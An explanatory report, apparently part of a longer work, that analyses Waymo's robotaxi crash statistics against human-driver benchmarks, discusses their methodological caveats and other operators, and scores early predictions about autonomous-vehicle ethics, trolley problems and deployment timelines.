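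Waymo now updates the comparison every few months. These are its results to June 2026, in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

These figures include every crash regardless of fault. Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility, because people usually claim against the party they blame. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment,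 Waymo had 86 and 90 per cent fewer.

Insurers are not yet ready to base prices on this evidence. Their trade association, NAMIC, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

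### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo calculates the human crash rate by dividing crashes in state police records by official estimates of the miles people drive. It counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways.

A fair human benchmark for robotaxis counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Robotaxi companies count only their own vehicles' crashes and miles, so their rates are comparable to the per-driver figure. In 2022, the national rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

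People also fail to report many crashes, while federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate for injury crashes by 0.68. Without that correction, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so its estimated reductions for those are probably slightly too low.

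The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, the benchmark should be 4.8.

The choice of area greatly affects the benchmark for San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used 1.27, because their area included Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo wasn't operating. Waymo's choice seems closer to the streets its vehicles used. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was still 76 per cent below the lower benchmark, though that result is based on only five crashes.

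### Do the results survive the objections?

Waymo's employees chose the methods for most of these studies. The company publishes the data behind its results, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but it is more reassuring that a different method gave a similar answer. Teoh and colleagues read the written accounts of 977 incidents that driverless-vehicle companies had reported between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They judged that only 22 per cent of the 736 genuine crashes on public roads would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases.

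Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. The study was not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

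Waymo may have easier routes than human drivers. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, and low speeds make injuries less likely. Its cities also get hardly any snow. But 41 per cent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human crashes, so it may drive more at night, when crash rates are higher. No public mileage figures are detailed enough to adjust for speed limits or time of day.

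Some driverless cars are empty when they crash, which also lowers the injury figures. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes above a minimum severity across all American operators. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. When Jang left out empty vehicles, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its results include people outside its vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injuries, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

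Empty miles do weaken Waymo's September 2026 claim that at least 841 people had avoided injury because of its vehicles. The estimate assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven the same distance. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, which is roughly the share in California, and each ride replaces a trip in a private car, the number falls to about 330. The figure of 841 would hold only if every ride replaced a taxi ride whose human driver covered just as many empty miles.

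The human average also includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers, and Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate without them because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. According to the RAND report, alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. If those shares applied to every kind of crash and never overlapped, removing those crashes would cut the human rate in the IIHS study from 4.06 to 1.89 per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be about 32 per cent lower. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, since alcohol probably plays a smaller part in minor crashes. But the British and UN standard is a careful and competent driver, who should do better than someone who is merely sober and awake, and none of these studies measures how much better.

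Waymo's vehicles might also brake in ways that lead others to hit them, without being blamed for the crashes. In the IIHS study, they ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

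### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

No federal rule requires companies to report their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that its researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They counted ten Zoox crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, all apparently with a human driver aboard. Cruise had 41 crashes in driverless operation before it stopped.

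Waymo's safety record is a poor guide to how safe other companies' vehicles are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's early driverless operations in San Francisco, when Waymo had driven about one million miles and Cruise about 750,000. Cruise's vehicles appear to have crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

Tesla's cars had driven only about 380,000 miles unsupervised by July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. Human drivers would average about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, and about one time in five they would have none. Even a perfect record would therefore be weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers.

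Tesla's own comparisons, which mostly concern its Level 2 software, show its cars travelling much further between crashes than the average American car. Critics object that a human was supervising, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. Drivers also use such systems heavily on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla's cars are newer than average, and its crash count leaves out many of the less severe crashes that the national figures include. A fair test would compare the same models on the same kinds of road, with and without the software, using one definition of a crash.

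No crash rate that can be compared with Waymo's is publicly known for Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai or WeRide. Baidu's quarterly mileage would be enough for a useful estimate if the company also published every crash and said which miles had staff aboard.

### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Waymo's low overall crash rate is consistent with its repeated failures around school buses, because vehicles spend very little time near stopped school buses. Suppose human drivers cause one injury crash at a stopped bus for every billion miles they drive, and a fleet with faulty software causes ten. The fleet would be ten times as dangerous around children getting off a bus, but the fault would add only 0.009 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.68, and its advantage over human drivers would still round to 82 per cent.

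Crash figures omit most such failures. They don't count a vehicle that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or one that blocks an ambulance, even if the patient dies. Hawkins reported in March 2026 that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

Human drivers make these mistakes too, but for many different reasons. One driver passes a bus while looking at a phone, and another because the sun is in their eyes. When a fleet shares software, a single fault can produce the same mistake in every vehicle at once. This makes the fault easier to find and correct, but it also means that a low average error rate gives little assurance about the next software release.

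### Is anyone worse off?

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by crash type. The figures below compare its injury crashes to June 2026 with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
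| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

No group in the table is worse off. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and better software can prevent only some of the crashes caused by inattentive drivers behind the car.

The IIHS study was less reassuring about cyclists, finding a crash rate 19 per cent higher than for human drivers. That estimate is based on three crashes, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62 per cent lower to more than three times higher. Waymo's newer figures deserve more weight because they cover over five times the distance, even though the company produced them.

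One danger robotaxis pose to cyclists is a passenger opening a door in front of them. Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious Waymo crashes and found that three happened this way, including two of the seven that caused significant injuries. Waymo's vehicles chime to warn passengers who are about to get out, but passengers can ignore the chime. Taxi doors also open at the roadside far more often than private car doors, so a per-mile comparison may hide a risk that depends on the number of drop-offs.

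Waymo's published categories do not separate children from adults or identify wheelchair users. These results therefore cannot show whether a fleet that is much safer for pedestrians in general is more dangerous for a small group of them.

### Is "safer than the average driver" enough?

The argument for accepting that standard is that the alternative is the average human driver. If a fleet only 10 per cent safer replaced 100 billion miles of human driving, about 109 fewer people would die, based on RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waiting for a better system would mean losing those lives. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

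Opponents reply that few drivers are average, so a sober, careful person who switches to a fleet 10 per cent safer than average may be taking on more risk. The software may also kill different people from those it saves, and a lower total does not help a pedestrian who would have been safe among human drivers. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, caution that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

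Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify which decision we are making. A fleet's average safety record is a sensible test of whether it should be on the road at all, and Waymo passes that test by a wide margin on city streets. But a good average is a poor reason to tolerate a known fault, because a company can usually correct the fault and keep the safety benefit. Under American recall law, NHTSA can already act on a defect without showing that the vehicle is less safe than average overall.

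Some problems are hard to handle because the only quick remedy is to stop the vehicles. California's freeway ban may have moved some passengers into cars with human drivers, who might be more dangerous on freeways than Waymo's vehicles were, even counting the incidents in work zones. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban has made those trips safer.

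## Which early predictions about these requirements came true?

Between 2013 and 2018, philosophers, engineers and company executives predicted what autonomous vehicles would have to do and how soon people would ride in them. Robotaxis have now driven enough miles to test most of these predictions. The table lists nine, each with a test based on the original claim.

| Prediction | Made | It succeeds if | Verdict, December 2026 |
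|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars will be common by about 2020 | 2016–17 | People in most large cities can use one by 2021 | Wrong |
| Companies must settle dilemma cases before launch | 2013–16 | They write and publish their answers first | Wrong about companies, partly right about law |
| Fear of being sacrificed will slow adoption | 2015–18 | People refuse cars or rides for that reason | No sign of it, but largely untested |
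| Dilemma cases are a poor guide to engineering | 2016–18 | Serious crashes turn on uncertainty and ordinary driving | Right |
| Rare events will be the main obstacle | 2018 | Most serious failures involve situations new to the developer | Half right |
| Test driving alone can't prove safety | 2014–16 | No developer proves it that way before launch | Right |
| Drivers won't be ready to take over in an emergency | 2014–16 | Drivers often respond too late | Right |
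| No driverless taxis with a free choice of stops before 2032 | 2018 | No major US city has them | Mostly wrong |
| No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | 2018 | Fewer than 50 have them at the end of 2027 | Open, but very likely right |

### Common by 2020

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Google, Nissan and Ford were among the companies that expected true driverless operation within five to ten years, according to Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*

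Ford never launched the car, and Argo AI, the self-driving company it funded with Volkswagen, closed in 2022. Google's forecast was more accurate, since its sister company Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver well within the ten years. But these cars are still far from common. Waymo has 4,488 vehicles, about one in 58,000 of the 260 million cars in the United States. They drive 6 million miles a week, roughly one in every 10,500 miles that Americans travel by road.

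Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has scored technology forecasts every January since 2018, collected 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true, even late. His standard is strict, since he does not count a car as driverless if a remote worker sometimes advises it. A more lenient judge might accept one or two of the predictions, but would still find that most had failed. When UN News announced the global rules of June 2026, it said they came a decade after predictions of widespread automated driving had failed.

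### Did anyone have to solve the trolley problem first?

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, brought the trolley problem to a wide audience in his 2013 Atlantic article *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*. He argued that programmers "will need to confront this decision", even if human drivers never do. Because programmers have time to think, he held them more to blame for a bad choice than drivers, who can be forgiven for a bad reflex.

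In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, argued that even a perfect autonomous vehicle will sometimes crash, and that its behaviour in the crash will follow logic someone wrote months or years earlier. In one of his examples, a car is waiting at a traffic signal, boxed in by other vehicles, when a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. The first death in a crash involving a fully driverless vehicle, in a San Francisco pile-up in January 2025, happened in much the same way.

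Goodall was right that such crashes would happen. Lin went further in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016). He argued that braking and handing over control would not be enough, and that cars would need "crash-optimization", software that picks the least harmful collision. He also held that carmakers had a duty to publish the answers they reached. As far as he knew, only BMW had formed an internal group to study the question, according to Stanford CIS's *Programming how self-driving cars handle dilemmas is a challenge*.

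As far as is publicly known, no operator of driverless vehicles has said how its cars would choose between victims. Companies launched their services anyway, and Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025.

*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* makes a weaker version of the claim, arguing that even if nobody explicitly programs a car for an unavoidable crash, its general driving software will determine what it does. This is true, and it is a good reason for engineers to check what their software does. But it doesn't count as a successful prediction, because it fits every possible outcome.

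Brooks predicted the opposite in 2018. He wrote that no car would use a programmed solution to the trolley problem in a crash before 2050. No such crash is publicly known. However, EU rules don't require a car to record the paths it rejected, so such a crash could happen without investigators recognising it.

### The Mercedes remark and European law

The best defence of the early ethicists is that lawmakers took up their questions, even though companies did not. Lin's 2016 chapter opens with a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old woman. Lin pointed out that Germany's constitution begins with human dignity and the right to life, and he doubted that German law could allow a company to sell a car that chose between people by age. The German ethics panel banned such choices in 2017, followed by the German parliament in 2021 and the European Commission in 2022.

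In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told Car and Driver that if a car could be sure of saving one person, it should save the one inside. He reasoned that nobody can tell what will happen to the people outside after the car swerves, whereas the car has some control over what happens to its occupants. Business Insider's headline was that Mercedes planned to let its cars "Kill Pedestrians in Dicey Situations" (quoted in Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*).

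Daimler, then the parent company, replied that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems had any right to weigh human lives, and that German law did not permit deciding for one person and against another. The German decree and the EU regulation of 2022 went further by specifically forbidding a car to prioritize protecting its occupants over people outside, the priority the magazine had reported.

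The ethicists' early work probably did shape this law, though the German constitution might have produced the ban on choosing by age without them. The rule on occupants looks more like a product of the public argument, since German lawyers call it the "Mercedes rule". The researchers also had direct links to officials. Jean-François Bonnefon, who led the 2015 surveys on sacrificing passengers, chaired the expert group that wrote the EU's 2020 report on the ethics of these vehicles. It's unclear whether the law has yet changed what any car does in a crash.

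### Buyers who would not be sacrificed

Surveys by Bonnefon and his colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger but did not want to own one. The researchers feared that a law requiring such cars would delay a safer technology. *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill*, a magazine article about the surveys, reported their view that public opinion would strongly influence how, or even whether, people accepted self-driving cars. In 2018 the Moral Machine team added that any solution ethicists agreed on would be "useless" if citizens rejected it and kept driving themselves.

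By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week. Nobody outside the company knows how its cars would behave in a dilemma, but passengers evidently don't insist on knowing before they ride. The delays had other causes. General Motors disbanded Cruise in December 2024, a year after the crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and California removed Waymo from its freeways because of how the company's cars behaved around work zones and police.

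This doesn't refute the original argument, which was about a law requiring cars to minimise casualties even at their passengers' expense, because no country has passed one. Nobody can yet buy a private car that drives itself everywhere without supervision, and a family choosing a car for ten years may have concerns that a taxi passenger doesn't. Lin had a related worry that people would avoid brands known for safety, such as Volvo, if autonomous cars were programmed to favour crashing into sturdy vehicles. That is also untested, because no company has said that its cars choose what to hit.

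### Are dilemma cases a poor guide?

Some philosophers soon objected to the comparison with trolleys. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, identified three differences:

- In a trolley case one person decides on the spot, using a few facts. Groups of people program cars well in advance and have to allow for a great many facts.
- Trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, which matter a great deal after a real crash.
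- The person at the switch knows what each choice will do, whereas a car's software has to work with probabilities.

They still thought companies must program cars for unavoidable crashes. Johannes Himmelreich went further in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), arguing that the important choices arise in mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk or turning left across traffic. Cars face these situations constantly, so even a small bias in the software affects many people.

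Goodall (2016) shifts his emphasis in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, which describes a car that calculates a 90 per cent chance that it has detected a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63 per cent chance that someone is about to enter the road, against a 2 per cent chance of a vehicle in the next lane. Whether the car should change lanes also depends on how severe each collision would be and whether braking would be enough, and trolley problems don't help with that calculation.

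He also showed how a simple ranking of what to avoid can go wrong. A car programmed to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a collision with another vehicle, even if braking would have made the collision much milder.

The crash record supports the critics. In Tempe, the software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg. In San Francisco, the car's software failed to recognise that a woman was under the car. In Santa Monica, the dispute is about how fast to drive past parked cars outside a school. Investigators have not reported that any of these cars weighed one victim against another.

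An emergency stop is the right response in most of the imagined cases, and harder braking would have helped Herzberg, but some critics have claimed too much for it. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that a car will always do best by making its best emergency stop. Braking does not help a car that is already stationary when somebody is about to hit it, or one that has stopped with a person underneath.

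The thought experiments still had some use. In one that both Lin and Goodall used, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A program that minimises harm would hit the rider with the helmet, and so punish people for being careful. An engineer can learn from this that "minimise harm" needs limits, even if the case never occurs. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021) argue in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* that the trolley problem drew attention away from matters such as testing, sensor quality and who is responsible for what. They are right about the public debate, but there is little evidence that the trolley problem distracted the engineers.

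Evans (2025), in the talk *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, told a UN technology conference to stop talking about the trolley problem. Evans places the problem in an "old school" that lasted from 2014 to 2020, and wants more attention given to privacy and to whether software recognises all kinds of people equally well.

### Rare events

Philip Koopman gave the best-known warning about rare events in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He argued that test-driving a car and fixing each failure might never make it safe enough, because the real world could keep producing surprises too rare to turn up in testing.

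Rare events were a serious obstacle. Several later failures involved them, including the pickup being towed backwards at an angle and the woman thrown into the path of the Cruise car. But many of the worst problems involved things that every developer knew about but that the software ranked or interpreted wrongly. School buses, road works and fire engines are rare on any given mile, yet a large fleet meets them every day.

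### Test miles and inattentive drivers

Goodall's 2014 paper reported a calculation by the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith. An autonomous car would need to drive 725,000 miles without any crash, or 300 million miles without a fatal one, to show with 99 per cent confidence that it crashes less often than human drivers.

RAND researchers concluded in 2016 that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to prove their safety that way, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025). Waymo's present fleet covers 300 million miles in less than a year. But to grow that large, it had to carry passengers before its safety was proven, as the researchers had said it would have to. The UN and the EU have since written approval rules that also use other evidence, such as safety cases and simulation.

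The warnings about human drivers also proved correct. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) described a test-track study in which a quarter of the participants read while the car drove itself, even with a researcher present. Goodall estimated from road-design standards that a driver would need 7 to 14 seconds to understand and respond to an unusual situation at 100 km/h. Lin cited simulator experiments suggesting that drivers could need up to 40 seconds.

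The Tempe crash and the Autopilot investigation later confirmed the warning about drivers who stop watching. UN rules now give a Level 3 driver at least ten seconds to take over, which is within Goodall's range, and require the car to handle sudden emergencies itself. Robotaxi companies don't rely on the passenger at all. Despite the warning, carmakers went on selling millions of Level 2 systems, which require the driver to keep watching.

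### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his forecasts on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. This wording favours a sceptic, because the forecast can't fail if the event never happens. For example, he gets credit for predicting that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and there still isn't one.

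His boldest forecast about taxis was that no major US city would have a driverless service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this". He does not accept that he was wrong, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo decides where they stop. He took about two dozen rides in 2025 and says the car rarely dropped him at his door.

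Brooks's point about stops has some merit, since the forecast did say "arbitrary". His point about remote staff is weaker, because the SAE levels allow a Level 4 vehicle to receive advice and Brooks has relaxed his own definition elsewhere. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer of 2026, he counts services with remote staff when judging his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He should therefore count such services in San Francisco too.

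He declared the 50-city forecast correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would end 2026 in ten cities and could not reach 50 within a year. Waymo was already in 15 by November, so it would need to more than triple that number. It plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, but mapping, testing and getting permission in 35 more cities in a year still looks infeasible.

He was too hopeful in predicting that some major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable district by 2031 so that driverless cars could operate freely there. He now says the forecast is in "grave danger" because no city except perhaps Singapore has considered such a ban.

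### What the early writers missed

None of the early works discussed here predicted that a thousand cars would stop at once because each was waiting for a person to answer the same question. Lin came closest in 2013, when he warned of "mega-accidents" among networked cars, comparable to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, but he was concerned about hackers causing them. Goodall warned in 2016 that a single car on a fast road might stop dead if its rules recommended no action.

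Companies had less excuse for missing the danger by the time of the San Francisco power cut, because a group of Cruise cars had blocked a street there for hours in June 2022. Brooks reports that even after the power cut, Waymo vehicles caused jams lasting several hours across the north of the city on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to watch the fireworks.

The early writers also didn't foresee that fixes might fail. Goodall urged engineers to think through the consequences of a decision "in design, rather than the patching phase", but he did not suggest that the patches might not work. Koopman warned of a stream of new hazards, but Waymo's vehicles kept having trouble with two familiar ones, school buses and closed freeway lanes, after the company had updated the whole fleet to deal with them.

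Goodall was too optimistic about explaining a car's decisions. He expected that investigators could recover the alternatives a car had considered and the logic behind its choice, so that a court could find out why it didn't swerve. Engineers can recover this information from some modular systems, but doing so may be impossible for an end-to-end network.

A smaller surprise was how much human help driverless taxis need. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car can't close it, so Waymo pays people about $20, through an app called Honk, to shut it.
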